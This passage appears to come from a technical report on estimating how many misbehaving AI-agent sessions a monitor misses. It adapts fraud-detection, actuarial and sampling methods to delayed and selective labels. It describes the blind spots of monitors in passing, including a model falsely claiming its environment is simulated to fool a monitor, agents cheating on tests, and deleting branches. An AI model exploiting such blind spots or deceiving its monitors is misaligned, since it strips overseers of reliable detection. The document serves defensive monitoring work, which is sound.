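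The earlier comparison with a frozen classifier showed that retraining on delayed samples alone achieved little. With a 15-day delay, this approach reached a card precision of 0.24 in the 2014–2015 data. Adding the separate feedback classifier raised precision to 0.38, no worse than the 0.37 achieved with a seven-day delay, because the researchers also doubled the feedback period when they lengthened the delay.

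To test a sudden change, the researchers joined payments from non-consecutive months into ten short streams, each with the change in the middle. After the change, card precision fell by 7.7% with the two classifiers and by 12.5% with delayed samples alone.

More investigators also helped, but only modestly. In the 2013 data, the two classifiers found 40% of the fraudulent cards it was possible to find with 100 checks a day, and 48% of those it was possible to find with 300.

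### A monitor that learns from its own alerts

A developer who retrains a monitor only on reviewed alerts is in much the same position as a bank that trains its fraud classifier only on investigators' feedback. Investigators would see little wrong with Worldline's feedback-only classifier, since 73% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent, a higher share than for any other design except the combined one. But it was worse at ranking the payments that investigators never checked. Its AUC of 0.87 means that it ranked a random genuine payment above a random fraud 13% of the time, compared with 6% for the classifier trained on delayed samples.

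The bank could measure that damage because labels for the other payments eventually came in. A monitor's developer might never get such labels. If the developer copied the bank's rule for undisputed payments, and nobody reported the 40 of 200 bad sessions that the monitor misses in the running example, the next monitor would be trained to treat those 40 as good behavior. In the month when half of the bad sessions used a new method, 120 of the 200 would enter the training set as harmless, which would train the monitor to ignore the new method.

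The Worldline results support giving reviewed alerts extra weight in training, since reweighting the feedback to resemble ordinary payments made the alerts less precise. But they also suggest keeping a second classifier that learns from cases the monitor didn't choose, such as users' reports and periodic searches of old transcripts. Where such labels are scarce, this second classifier would be much weaker than the bank's, which learned from more than a million payments.

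Later work at Worldline compared ways to update a classifier from delayed labels. *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection* (Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues, 2024) tested neural networks on about 50 million online payments with a seven-day delay. The researchers discarded the most recent week of data, including any feedback from investigators, so the study covers only late labels. Of the 100 cards flagged each day, 20.5% were fraudulent when the network was never updated and 22.6% when the researchers trained a new one every day. The best method, which reached 26.2%, updated ten networks daily and penalized them for giving similar answers so that they would learn different patterns.

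The same study tested how much networks forgot about older payments as they learned from newer ones. With some updating methods, the networks lost much of their accuracy on earlier days, which matters because old types of fraud come back, for instance at holidays. The researchers preferred a group of ten networks in which only the last layer kept learning. Its precision was 25.4%, slightly lower than the best method's, but it forgot less.

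Monitors of AI agents face a similar risk. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, training a small model on examples of unsafe code made it worse at noticing exploited loopholes. A developer who updates a monitor on this month's few confirmed cases should therefore retest it on the kinds of misbehavior confirmed in earlier months.

### Counting cases that nobody has reported yet

Late labels also distort the figures that people use to judge a classifier. Mao and colleagues gave Microsoft's classifier recent fraud rates as inputs, so that its scores could respond to a new wave of fraud without retraining. They calculated these rates over the past four and eight weeks for each product, billing country and so on. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding these inputs raised recall by about 2% for one business and 12% for another. But the rates known at the time were lower than the final ones, because some chargebacks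 hadn't arrived yet.

Insurers have long faced this problem, since they must set money aside for accidents that have happened but nobody has reported yet. Their standard tool is the chain-ladder method, which estimates how many reports are still missing from recent periods by using older periods, for which nearly all the reports are in.

The table shows an invented example in which a developer receives reports of misbehavior by its agents. For each month's sessions, it counts the reports that had arrived 30, 60, 90 and 120 days after the month ended. Actuaries call this a development triangle because the later entries for recent months are still blank.

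| Month of the sessions | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 32 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| February | 24 | 34 | 45 | |
| March | 40 | 60 | | |
| April | 30 | | | |

The developer first calculates how much the counts grow from one column to the next, using only months that have an entry in both:

30 to 60 days: (50 + 34 + 60) / (32 + 24 + 40) = 1.5

60 to 90 days: (60 + 45) / (50 + 34) = 1.25

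90 to 120 days: 80 / 60 = 1.33

Multiplying the three factors gives 2.5, so about 40% (1/2.5) of the eventual reports arrive within 30 days. April has 30 reports so far, so the developer should expect 30 × 2.5 = 75 in total. The same method gives 100 for March and 60 for February. April's corrected total is close to January's, although the uncorrected count makes it look as if April had less than half as much misbehavior.

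The estimate of 75 is rough. Even if exactly 40% of reports arrive within 30 days on average, the final total could be anywhere between about 55 and 95 by chance. The last factor also rests on a single month. The calculation assumes that no reports arrive after 120 days, whereas actuaries add a "tail" factor for very late claims. Anthropic discovered its January break-in about seven months after it happened, so a four-month triangle would have missed it.

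The method breaks down when there are hardly any cases. If April had no reports yet, multiplying by 2.5 would still give zero. Insurers can instead use the Bornhuetter-Ferguson technique, which Friedland covers in the actuarial textbook *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*. It estimates the total from earlier experience, then adds the share that should still be unreported to the reports already received. If the developer expected 10 cases in a normal month and 60% of reports usually take more than 30 days, the estimate would be 0 + 10 × 0.6 = 6. This is more sensible for rare misbehavior, but with so few reports the estimate depends mostly on the developer's initial guess.

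### Why recent recall looks too high

Reviewers confirm an alert within days, but a missed case comes to light only when someone notices the harm. A monitor's recall therefore looks best for the most recent month, whether or not the monitor has improved. In the running example it flags 160 bad sessions and misses 40, a true recall of 80%. Suppose, generously, that people eventually report all 40 misses, with the same delays as in the triangle:

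| Days since the month ended | Misses reported so far | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 | 91% |
| 60 | 24 | 87% |
| 90 | 30 | 84% |
| 120 | 40 | 80% |

The error can hide a serious decline in recall. If true recall fell to 60%, the monitor would flag 120 bad sessions and miss 80. After 30 days, people would have reported 32 of those misses, and recall would appear to be 120/152, or 79%. A developer comparing that with the true figure of 80% for older months would see almost no change.

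To correct the figure, the developer should scale up only the misses. In the original example, this gives 16 × 2.5 = 40 expected misses, so recall is 160/200, or 80%. Scaling the alerts too would cancel out the factor and leave recall at 91%.

The correction covers only reports that will eventually arrive. Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, a theoretical paper from Mastercard, gives the example of 10,000 frauds in an invented card network. The network blocks 4,000 of the payments and never confirms that they were fraud. Another 2,000 go through but nobody reports them, and 1,500 reports have yet to arrive when the network trains its classifier. That leaves 2,500 labels, about 200 of them wrong. A perfect chain-ladder estimate would raise the count to 4,000 by including the late reports, but it would still miss the other 6,000 frauds.

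The unreported share could be far larger for agents. If people only ever report half of the monitor's 40 misses, the corrected recall will settle at 160/180, or 89%, no matter how long the developer waits.

### When the delays themselves change

The chain-ladder method assumes that reports about recent months will arrive at the same pace as reports about earlier months. Suppose the developer hires more support staff, and 60% of reports now arrive within 30 days instead of 40%. Of the monitor's 40 misses, 24 are known after a month. The old factor scales these up to 60, so estimated recall falls to 73% although the monitor has not changed. If the staff fell behind and only 20% of reports arrived within 30 days, the estimate would rise to 89%.

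Friedland shows how actuaries check for such changes. One insurer in the book introduced a new claims-processing system. By the end of the first year, it had closed about 14% of reported claims for accidents in 2002 to 2005, but 27% for accidents in 2008. An actuary who used the old pattern to project the final number of claims from those already closed would get nearly double the correct number. The ratio of closed to reported claims reveals the change, because it compares two counts for accidents of the same age.

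A developer could do the same by recording when each investigation opened and ended. If the share of investigations completed within 30 days jumps, the old growth factors no longer apply to recent months. A one-off search, such as Anthropic's in July 2026, can also distort the triangle because it adds cases to several past months at once without showing how quickly future cases will come to light.

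Early labels may be unrepresentative as well as few. Friedland notes that insurers generally close simple, cheap claims first. If they start closing claims faster, those still open are on average harder and more expensive, even if the accidents are the same as before. Dhama warns of a similar bias in card fraud, where clear-cut cases may be labeled sooner than ambiguous ones and delays also differ between banks, payment types and countries. A monitor that performs well on last month's confirmed cases may therefore have been tested only on easy ones.

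Using a separate triangle for each kind of misbehavior would solve part of this problem. Deleted files might produce complaints within days and leaked data only after months, so a shift from one to the other would change the overall delay. But few developers have enough confirmed cases to split them by kind.

### Training on labels that may still change

The chain-ladder method corrects totals, but a classifier learns from individual cases. Online advertisers had to deal with late labels when predicting which clicks would lead to a purchase, because a customer may buy up to a month after clicking. If an advertiser labels every click without a purchase as a failure, many recent labels will be wrong, but if it waits a month to label them, the classifier will be out of date.

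Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, added a second model that predicts the delay. Together the two models estimate how likely it is that a purchase is still to come. *Display advertising* (2017) describes the result as a mixture model, because clicks without a purchase are a mixture of those that will never lead to one and those that haven't done so yet. Applied to a session that nobody has reported after e days, the reasoning gives:

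P(bad | no report after e days) = p · S(e) / (1 − p + p · S(e))

Here p is the probability that the session was bad, judged from its contents alone, and S(e) is the share of reports that take longer than e days. Chapelle assumed exponential delays, so the same fraction of outstanding reports arrives in each equal period. If that fraction is 40% every 30 days, S(30) is 0.6 and S(120) is about 0.13. For a session with a p of 3%, the probability that it was bad falls to 1.8% after 30 days without a report and to 0.4% after 120.

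The developer can use these probabilities in training instead of labeling the session harmless on a fixed date. The lack of any confirmed misbehavior then counts as weak evidence of harmlessness at first and stronger evidence as time passes. Real delays often don't follow an exponential curve, and some rise and fall periodically, so later versions of the model estimate the shape of the delay distribution from the data.

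Agents pose a larger difficulty because a bad session may never come to anyone's attention, whereas an advertiser can generally record a purchase when it happens. If people only ever report half of all bad sessions, 120 days without a report is weak evidence that the session in the example was fine, and the chance that it was bad is still 1.7%.

### How long to wait, and what to use in the meantime

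Dhama also calculates how long a card network should wait before it trains on recent payments. In a simplified model, the total error after waiting Δ days is:

error(Δ) = C₁ / (1 − e^(−λΔ)) + C₂ · Δ

The first term shrinks as labels arrive at rate λ, and the second grows as the data become outdated. C₁ measures how much error a shortage of labels causes, and C₂ measures how fast fraud changes. The calculation assumes the network has already corrected for how its labels were selected.

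Solving the equation exactly with the illustrative numbers in Dhama's paper gives a best wait of about 31 days, or 10 days if fraud changes ten times faster. Faster change therefore favors earlier training, as Dhama argues. But Dhama also concludes that the best wait is close to zero for a typical card network, where half of the labels arrive within 23 days. That conclusion relies on an approximation that holds only when fraud changes slowly. With no wait, there would be no labels and the first term would be infinite.

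Developers can shorten the wait by using early proxies, which are signals that they can observe soon after an event and that tend to go with the eventual label. *Mind the Gap* (Sarig, Guy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta predicts which users will fail to pay for its services. The true labels take weeks or months to arrive, so Meta creates provisional ones from signals observed shortly after each transaction. These are less accurate than the final labels, but they reflect current behavior. In live use, the method produced a statistically significant increase in revenue after subtracting losses from nonpayment.

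For a coding agent, a proxy might be whether the user restores a backup or reverses the agent's changes within an hour. Suppose users do this after half of bad sessions and 1% of harmless ones. If 1 in 5,000 sessions is bad, a session followed by such a reversal has only about a 1% chance of being bad. That is about 50 times the base rate, so the signal is useful in training as a probability that the session was bad, but not as a label.

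The developer would have to estimate that 1% from older months for which most labels had arrived, and the estimate could become wrong if users began to reverse harmless changes more often. The proxy would also miss the cases that complaints miss, since a user who doesn't know that an agent cheated on its tests has no reason to restore a backup.

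## How can one learn about cases the classifier blocked or never flagged?

Some labels never arrive, because customers can't dispute a payment that the classifier blocked and nobody reports a bad case that went unnoticed. Payment companies recover some of the missing labels by letting through a random few of the payments they would otherwise block, while insurers have tried to correct for missing labels with a statistical model. Developers of AI agents often have an easier option, because their logs show what an agent did or tried to do.

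### How blocking distorts the next training set

Stripe processes online payments for other businesses and scores each one for the risk that the cardholder will later dispute it as fraud. In the talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Michael Manapat described how a model that worked well got worse when the company retrained it. In his account, engineers at the end of 2013 trained a model on payments from January to September and tested it on October's. They left out November and December because disputes over those payments were still coming in. The test went well, so Stripe began blocking every payment that scored above 50 out of 100.

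A year later the engineers repeated the process with the same features, algorithm and amount of data. The new model did much worse in the October test and then in live use. Manapat attributed the drop to the old model's blocking. He said that fraudsters do change their behavior, but that this wasn't the reason for such a large drop.

Stripe had spent the year blocking the fraud that the old model detected, and a blocked payment never gets a label. As a result, Manapat wrote in an earlier summary of the talk, the next training set contains far fewer frauds, and a model trained on it becomes biased toward the kinds that the old model let through.

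Suppose that 90,000 of a million payments are fraudulent and the old model blocks 80,000 of them. The new model can then learn only from the other 10,000, all of which the old model scored as low-risk. When the new model replaces the old one, it has to handle all 90,000, but its training data included few examples like the 80,000 that the old model caught easily.

The October test set had the same gap, so part of the drop probably came from a harder test, but the poor live results suggest that the model was also worse. This is an engineer's diagnosis, not a controlled comparison, and changes in fraud may have contributed.

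Blocking also keeps Stripe from answering simpler questions. If a shop complains that Stripe is turning away good customers, the company can't look up how many of the blocked payments were honest. It also can't tell what would happen if it raised the threshold from 50 to 70, because it has no outcomes for payments that scored in that range.

### Letting a few blocked payments through

The simplest remedy in Manapat's talk is to pick 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked, at random, and let them through. Stripe then waits to see which ones cardholders dispute. He illustrated this with invented numbers for a million payments:

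| Score | Payments | Outcome known | Known frauds | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

Of the 5,000 high-scoring payments that went through, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the model's precision is about 80%. Stripe let through one in 20 high-scoring payments, so those 4,000 frauds represent about 80,000. Estimated recall is 80,000 out of 90,000 total frauds, or 0.89.

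With so many cases, chance would move the estimate by only about 0.003 either way. But Stripe would have to let through 4,000 frauds it could have stopped.

The same weights correct the training data. Engineers leave out the payments Stripe blocked and give each high-scoring payment that went through a weight of 20, whether it turned out honest or fraudulent. The weighted data then have roughly the mix of payments Stripe would have seen if it had blocked nothing.

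The chance of letting a payment through doesn't have to be the same for every payment, as long as Stripe knows what it was. If p_i is the chance for payment i, the general estimate is:

number of frauds ≈ sum of 1/p_i over all frauds that went through

This is called inverse-probability weighting. A fraud with a p of 0.05 has one chance in 20 of entering the sum and counts as 20 when it does, so on average it counts once. The estimated recall at any threshold is the total weight of the known frauds above it divided by the total weight of all known frauds.

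Manapat worked through a tiny example with four payments that went through:

| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Honest |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | Honest |
| 65 | 0.20 | 5 | Fraud |

The payments above a threshold of 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. The known frauds have a total weight of 6, so recall is 5/6, or 83%. At a threshold of 62, precision would be 100% and recall would still be 83%. At 40, precision would be 60% and recall 100%. Stripe can make these comparisons without using the other thresholds, and it can test any number of new models on the same records. Manapat said the idea came from research at Microsoft and Facebook on online advertising, where a company learns only about clicks on the ads it chose to show.

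The method depends on records that Stripe keeps for each payment: the score, the chance of letting it through, what the model would have done and what actually happened. That chance must be above zero for every kind of payment the estimate is meant to cover, because weighting can't correct for a kind that never goes through.

Manapat added that the cases must be independent. A thief whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, and those ten attempts are really one event. Stripe should therefore choose at random, once per checkout session, whether to allow or block all of its payments.

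### Why the chance should fall as the score rises

Letting through 5% of all payments above the threshold is wasteful. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so letting it through costs money and reveals little. One that scores 51 could easily be honest, and payments like it matter most when the company considers a new threshold. Manapat imagined a risk team with $10,000 a month to lose on deliberate tests. The team should spend most of that on payments just above the threshold and let through perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those with the highest scores.

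If the chance falls too steeply, however, the estimates become unstable. A payment that had one chance in 10,000 of going through gets a weight of 10,000. In the example with a million payments, one extra fraud with that weight would raise the estimated number of frauds from 90,000 to 100,000. When Stripe first tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90 days, the figures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

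A rough calculation suggests that the chance of letting a payment through should fall less steeply as fraud becomes more likely. Suppose that every fraud costs the same and that the company estimates the fraud rate separately for each band of scores. For a given total loss, it estimates total fraud most accurately by making this chance proportional to √(1 − q), where q is the fraud rate in the band. Payments in a band with 99% fraud should then go through about one-seventh as often as those in a band with 50% fraud, a much smaller difference than the 500-fold gap between 5% and one in 10,000.

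Manapat recommended bootstrapping to estimate how uncertain an estimate of precision or recall is. An analyst draws a new set of records at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates both measures. After about 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results shows the uncertainty, though it can be misleading if the records contain only a few frauds with very large weights.

### Modeling who gets audited

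Insurers have a related problem because claims adjusters choose only a small minority of claims for audit. A model trained on those claims will overestimate fraud among ordinary ones. In *Selection Bias and Auditing Policies for Insurance Claims*, Pinquet, Ayuso and Guillen (2007) tried to correct this bias without random audits, using data from adjusters who were free to choose which claims to audit.

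Their model, a bivariate probit with censoring, has two linked equations. In the general form that the manual for Stata's *heckprobit*, a command in a statistics package, sets out, they are:

the insurer audits the claim if z·γ + u > 0

the claim is fraudulent if x·β + ε > 0

Here x and z are recorded facts about the claim, and β and γ are the weights the model learns. The terms u and ε stand for everything else that affects the audit decision and the presence of fraud. The model assumes that both are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation ρ.

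The correlation ρ reflects what adjusters notice but don't record. *Strategies for detecting fraudulent claims in the automobile insurance industry* (Viaene, Ayuso and colleagues, 2007) reports that many insurers leave individual adjusters to combine warning signs into an overall suspicion, and adjusters don't always agree. If an adjuster audits a claim because the story sounded rehearsed, and such hunches are often right, ρ is positive, and audited claims are more often fraudulent than unaudited ones that look identical on file.

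The effect can be large. Suppose that 5% of a group of claims with identical files are fraudulent, and that adjusters audit 10% of the group. If ρ is 0.5, about 19% of the audited claims will be fraudulent, compared with 3.4% of the others. An ordinary model trained on the audited claims would predict a 19% fraud rate for the whole group, nearly four times the true rate.

The two-equation model uses all the claims, including those without labels. With Φ for the normal distribution function and Φ₂ for its two-variable version, it assigns each claim one of three probabilities:

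audited and fraudulent: Φ₂(x·β, z·γ; ρ)

audited and honest: Φ₂(−x·β, z·γ; −ρ)

not audited: Φ(−z·γ)

A computer searches for the values of β, γ and ρ that make the observed audits and findings most likely. If the estimated ρ is zero, the two equations can be fitted separately, and the ordinary model was correct.

Pinquet and colleagues could check the result because the insurer had investigated some of the claims in their data at random, as Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) point out in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. Pinquet and colleagues found that the two-equation model corrected the overestimate and gave results close to those from random auditing, but the results were somewhat unstable and depended on which variables went into the equations. Although the estimation itself didn't use random audits, nobody could have known that the model worked without them.

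This instability is a familiar weakness of such models. *On identification and estimation of Heckman models* (Cook, Lee and Newberger, 2021) explains that a convincing estimate needs a variable that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome. In the insurance example, it might be how busy the adjuster was on the day the claim arrived. Without such a variable, the estimate of ρ depends entirely on the assumption that the unrecorded factors are normally distributed, which one generally can't test with the data. Simulations show that with a valid variable, the model often works well even when that assumption is wrong.

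Leaving a variable out of the fraud equation just to create one can give worse results than making no correction. Even with a sound model, the best-fitting values are hard to find. Cook and colleagues cite a review that found several published estimates were not the best fit.

When no suitable variable exists, they recommend fixing ρ at several plausible values to see how much the answer changes. In the invented example, the insurer knows only that adjusters audited 10% of the claims and found fraud in 19% of those. The overall fraud rate then depends heavily on the assumed correlation:

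| Assumed ρ | Fraud among all claims |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 2.6% |

A small data set may not narrow this down much. In the example in Stata's manual, which uses 95 households, the estimate of ρ is −0.70, with a 95% interval from −0.999 to 0.96.

Whether the model would help a developer of AI agents depends on who picked the cases. In a study of tax audits, Battaglini (2024) notes that selective labels cause bias if the agency chooses audits partly on relevant information that the analyst doesn't have. User reports and employees' denials probably have this problem, because people react to things that the log doesn't record. When the monitor alone raises the alerts, the developer has all the information the monitor used, so there is no hidden information for ρ to capture. But the developer still lacks labels for sessions below the threshold.

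A few random audits would help in both situations. They provide labels below the threshold, and the random draw is an ideal variable for the audit equation because it affects which sessions get audited but can't affect whether a session was bad.

### Why reweighting failed on investigators' feedback

Researchers can also try to estimate the chance of selection after the fact, when nobody set it in advance. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did this for the card fraud classifier trained only on feedback, the labels from investigators' checks of the riskiest cards. They gave each payment x with label y the weight:

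w = P(selected) / P(selected | x, y)

In theory this makes the feedback resemble all payments. A payment with a 90% chance of selection gets one-ninetieth of the weight of a payment with a 1% chance. In practice it made the classifier worse:

| | Alert precision | Card precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015, unweighted | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 2014–2015, weighted | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| 2013, unweighted | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
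| 2013, weighted | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The researchers attribute this to the close correlation between a payment's chance of being checked and its chance of being fraudulent. Investigators check payments that look fraudulent, so the payments most likely to be fraudulent get the smallest weights, and the classifier learns least from the cases that most resemble the ones it has to find.

That accounts for the less precise alerts, but the AUC also fell, even though weighting should at least have improved the ranking of ordinary payments. This is likely because almost all ordinary payments had no chance of selection. Investigators saw only the 100 riskiest cards a day, and no weighting can make the payments on those cards represent the millions that nobody checked. Stripe also varies the chance of selection, lowering it as the risk of fraud rises, but it sets the chances itself and keeps them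 above zero. It also learns the outcomes of payments below its threshold. Some of the loss may have come from using a different kind of random forest for the weighted classifier than for the unweighted one.

As a check, the researchers replaced the feedback with payments drawn at random from those above €500, keeping the number of payments and the share of fraud the same. Selection now depended on the amount rather than on how suspicious a payment looked. This time, the classifier corrected by weighting beat an uncorrected one.

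A developer who reweights reviewed alerts to resemble all of an agent's traffic would have the same problem the researchers had with feedback. Sessions below the monitor's threshold had no chance of review, so the alerts can't represent them. Reviewing a random sample of those sessions would give each one a known chance of selection.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected fraud investigators to ignore requests to check payments chosen only because they would be informative, since investigators want to catch as much fraud as possible. Each such check also leaves a riskier card unchecked.

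Simulations by Revelas and colleagues show that an insurer that always investigates the riskiest claims can misjudge what predicts fraud. Each simulated claim had two characteristics between 0 and 1, and both had a true weight of 1 in determining the risk of fraud. A model that always chose the riskiest claim picked one with both characteristics at 1 every time, so it could learn the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it between them. After 1,000 investigations, it had settled on the wrong values. When the researchers instead chose claims at random, with chances proportional to their predicted risk, the model learned the correct weights.

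This setting was very simple, with only two characteristics, so the problem may be less severe for real classifiers. Real investigators also see more than one kind of claim. But the compromise is practical, because the insurer still investigates risky claims most often and every claim has some chance of selection.

### Reading the logs of unflagged sessions

Stripe can't tell from a payment record alone whether the card's owner made the payment, so it has to wait for a dispute. An agent's log usually contains much more evidence, including the user's request, the commands the agent ran and the results, so reviewers can often judge from it whether the agent misbehaved. Because the session is already over, reading its log doesn't allow any new harm.

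A developer who keeps complete logs can also go back months later to draw a new random sample, or recheck an old one with a better monitor. Anthropic could scan 481 million transcripts only because it had kept them. Stripe, by contrast, must decide whether to let a payment through before it happens.

Inverse-probability weighting works here too. In the running example, reviewers read all 5,159 alerts, each with a weight of 1. Suppose they also read a random 1% of the 994,841 sessions that raised no alert, about 9,948 sessions, each with a weight of 100. The estimated recall is the number of bad sessions among the alerts divided by the sum of that number and 100 times the number of bad sessions in the sample.

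The estimated number of misses is right on average but very noisy. The monitor missed only 40 bad sessions, so in about two months out of three the sample would contain none of them and estimated recall would be 100%. If the sample contained one, the estimate would fall to 160/260, or 62%. Measuring rare misses precisely requires far more reviews or a better way to choose which sessions to review.

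Reviewers can sample sessions below the threshold so that the chance of review rises with the score. This is the opposite of Stripe's rule for blocked payments, because reading a log takes about the same time whether the session was good or bad, and missed cases are more likely to be just below the threshold. Low-scoring sessions still need some chance of review, since a new kind of misbehavior may score as low as ordinary behavior.

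Reviewers' mistakes matter much more in this sample than among the alerts. If reviewers wrongly judge 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions to be misbehavior, they will produce about 10 false findings in 9,948 sessions, compared with an average of 0.4 real ones. After weighting, those 10 would add about 1,000 missed cases to the estimate. The developer should therefore have a second person check every finding before it enters the estimate, which takes little work because there are so few findings.

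Reviewers can also miss evidence that is in the log. A reviewer could accept a model's false claim that its environment is simulated, as one of Anthropic's monitors did. Some harm, such as an outsider's later misuse of leaked data, may not appear in the log.

The sample may not be fully random either. If reviewers can read sessions only from users who have agreed to review, and those users give their agents different work from everyone else, the estimate applies only to users who agreed.

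### Judging actions that never happened

For blocked actions, logs solve much of Stripe's problem because reviewers can see which command the agent tried to run and what the user had asked for. If an agent tried to delete a shared branch when the user had asked only for a list of old branches, reviewers can label the attempt as misbehavior even though the deletion was blocked.

Reading the blocked attempts would do much less harm than Stripe's method of letting some through at random, and it would give a more precise count. Suppose the monitor in the running example blocked the 5,159 sessions it flagged, 160 of them bad, and the developer let 5% through at random. About 8 bad sessions would go ahead each month. That number could easily vary by chance from 3 to 14, so the developer's estimate of the bad sessions it blocked would range from 60 to 280. If reviewers read all the blocked attempts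 instead, they could count the bad ones directly, and no harm would result.

A developer can therefore avoid Stripe's training gap by labeling blocked attempts and keeping them in the training data. Dropping those sessions because the monitor had already blocked them would bring the gap back.

Reviewers can't see what would have happened without the block. The branch might have held a month of unsaved work or nothing of value, and the agent might have noticed its mistake and restored it. The attempt is usually enough to measure how often blocks are right. But setting a threshold based on harm also requires knowing how much damage the blocked actions would have done, and reviewers can only guess at that.

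A block also changes the rest of the session, since the agent may take a safer route or stop to ask the user, as OpenAI's coding agent does. The logs therefore don't show what the agent would have done if the blocked action had succeeded. If agents tend to do the worst damage late in a session, a monitor that blocks them early will leave few examples of that damage for training.

To learn about outcomes, a developer has to let some actions proceed, which is acceptable only where the harm is contained. For instance, the agent could continue in a disposable copy of the project with no connection to live systems and no real credentials. Manapat's point about independence also applies here, so the random choice should cover the whole session. If the monitor blocked the agent's next attempt, the developer would learn little about what the first one would have led to.

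Containment needs testing before anyone relies on it, as the configuration error in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed.

Some actions can't be contained, such as sending a customer's data to an outside address. The developer should never let these through just to improve an estimate. Their chance of going ahead is then zero, so results from the contained sessions can't represent them, and reviewers will have to judge them by the attempt alone.

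## How much human review does it take to measure rare misses?

In the running example, a team that randomly picked 3,000 of the 994,841 unflagged sessions to read each month would find one of the 40 bad ones about every eight months. The team can do better by choosing carefully which sessions to read, but bad sessions that the monitor rates as low-risk remain very hard to count.

### What a clean sample proves

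Suppose reviewers read n random unflagged sessions and find no misbehavior. If a share p of unflagged sessions is bad, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance gives a 95% upper limit:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has had a suspected side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. The 3 applies only to 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other levels, and at 99% the limit is about 4.6/n.

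For 3,000 clean reviews the limit is 0.1%, or 995 missed sessions. With 160 bad sessions caught, the monitor's recall could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. Larger samples narrow the range slowly:

| Random reviews, all clean | Misses at most | Recall at least | Chance of a clean sample if there are 40 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 995 | 14% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 298 | 35% | 67% |
| 30,000 | 99 | 62% | 29% |
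| 75,000 | 40 | 80% | 4% |

The last column shows that a sample large enough to give a useful limit will probably contain a miss. Finding one miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

Estimating the number of misses takes even more review than putting a limit on it. To estimate the 40 misses to within 50%, with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 276,000 sessions, or 28% of the unflagged traffic.

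Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the general rule for a sample drawn at random from all traffic. To estimate recall R with a standard error of w when the base rate is b, one needs about this many labels:

N ≈ R(1 − R) / (w² · b)

Measuring a recall of 80% with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 320,000 human reviews if the base rate is 1 in 5,000. Halving the base rate doubles the number of reviews. Tests of how often language models themselves fail also need large samples. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs of a model typically show no failures, and measuring the rate before and after fine-tuning takes a few hundred thousand runs.

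A developer can pool audits over time. With 3,000 clean reviews a month for twelve months, the upper limit would be 83 misses in an average month. But a year's average can hide a recent decline in the classifier's performance, which is what the developer most needs to detect. The limit also assumes that reviewers recognize all the misbehavior they see. If they recognize only 80% of it, the upper limit from 3,000 clean reviews rises from 995 misses to about 1,240.

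### Reading the sessions just below the threshold

A monitor that ranks reasonably well will place many of its misses just below the threshold. Suppose 30 of the 40 misses are in the top 1% of unflagged scores, a group of 9,948 sessions. If reviewers do all 3,000 reviews in that group, they can expect to find about nine bad sessions, compared with 0.12 in a random sample of the same size from all unflagged sessions.

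This is stratified sampling. The developer divides the unflagged sessions into groups, or strata, by score and draws a random sample from each. If stratum h has N_h sessions, and reviewers read n_h of them and find k_h bad ones, then:

estimated misses = sum over strata of N_h · k_h / n_h

variance ≈ sum over strata of N_h² · (1 − n_h/N_h) · p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

Here p_h is the share of bad sessions in the stratum. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and the true count usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. For a fixed number of reviews, the variance is smallest under a rule called Neyman allocation:

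n_h proportional to N_h · √(p_h(1 − p_h))

When bad sessions are rare, a session's chance of review should therefore rise with the square root of its chance of being bad. In the example, a session in the top 1% is about 300 times as likely to be bad as one in the rest, so it should be about 17 times as likely to be read. But the rest is 99 times as large and still receives most of the reviews:

| How the 3,000 reviews are spent | Top 1% | Rest | Misses found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
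|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30 | 2,970 | 0.12 | 115 |
| Half in each | 1,500 | 1,500 | 4.5 | 82 |
| Neyman allocation | 445 | 2,555 | 1.4 | 67 |
| All in the top 1% | 3,000 | 0 | 9.0 | No estimate for the rest |

The best plan for estimating the total finds fewer than two bad sessions a month, and its standard error of 67 is still larger than the actual total of 40 misses. The last plan estimates the 30 misses near the threshold with a useful standard error of about 8, but it provides no information about the other 10.

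Reporting the two groups separately would probably make sense, with an estimate for the top 1% and an upper limit for the rest. That limit would be loose, because even finding no misses in 2,555 reviews of the rest would be consistent with up to about 1,160 misses there.

The separate figures matter most when misbehavior changes. In the month when half of the 200 bad sessions use a new method, the monitor misses about 120. About 20 of those use the old method, and 15 of the 20 should be in the top 1%. Sessions that use the new method score like honest work, so only about one of the 100 will be there. The top 1% now holds about 16 misses, down from 30. A developer who audited only that group would conclude that misses had nearly halved, although the total had tripled.

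### What better sampling gains in practice

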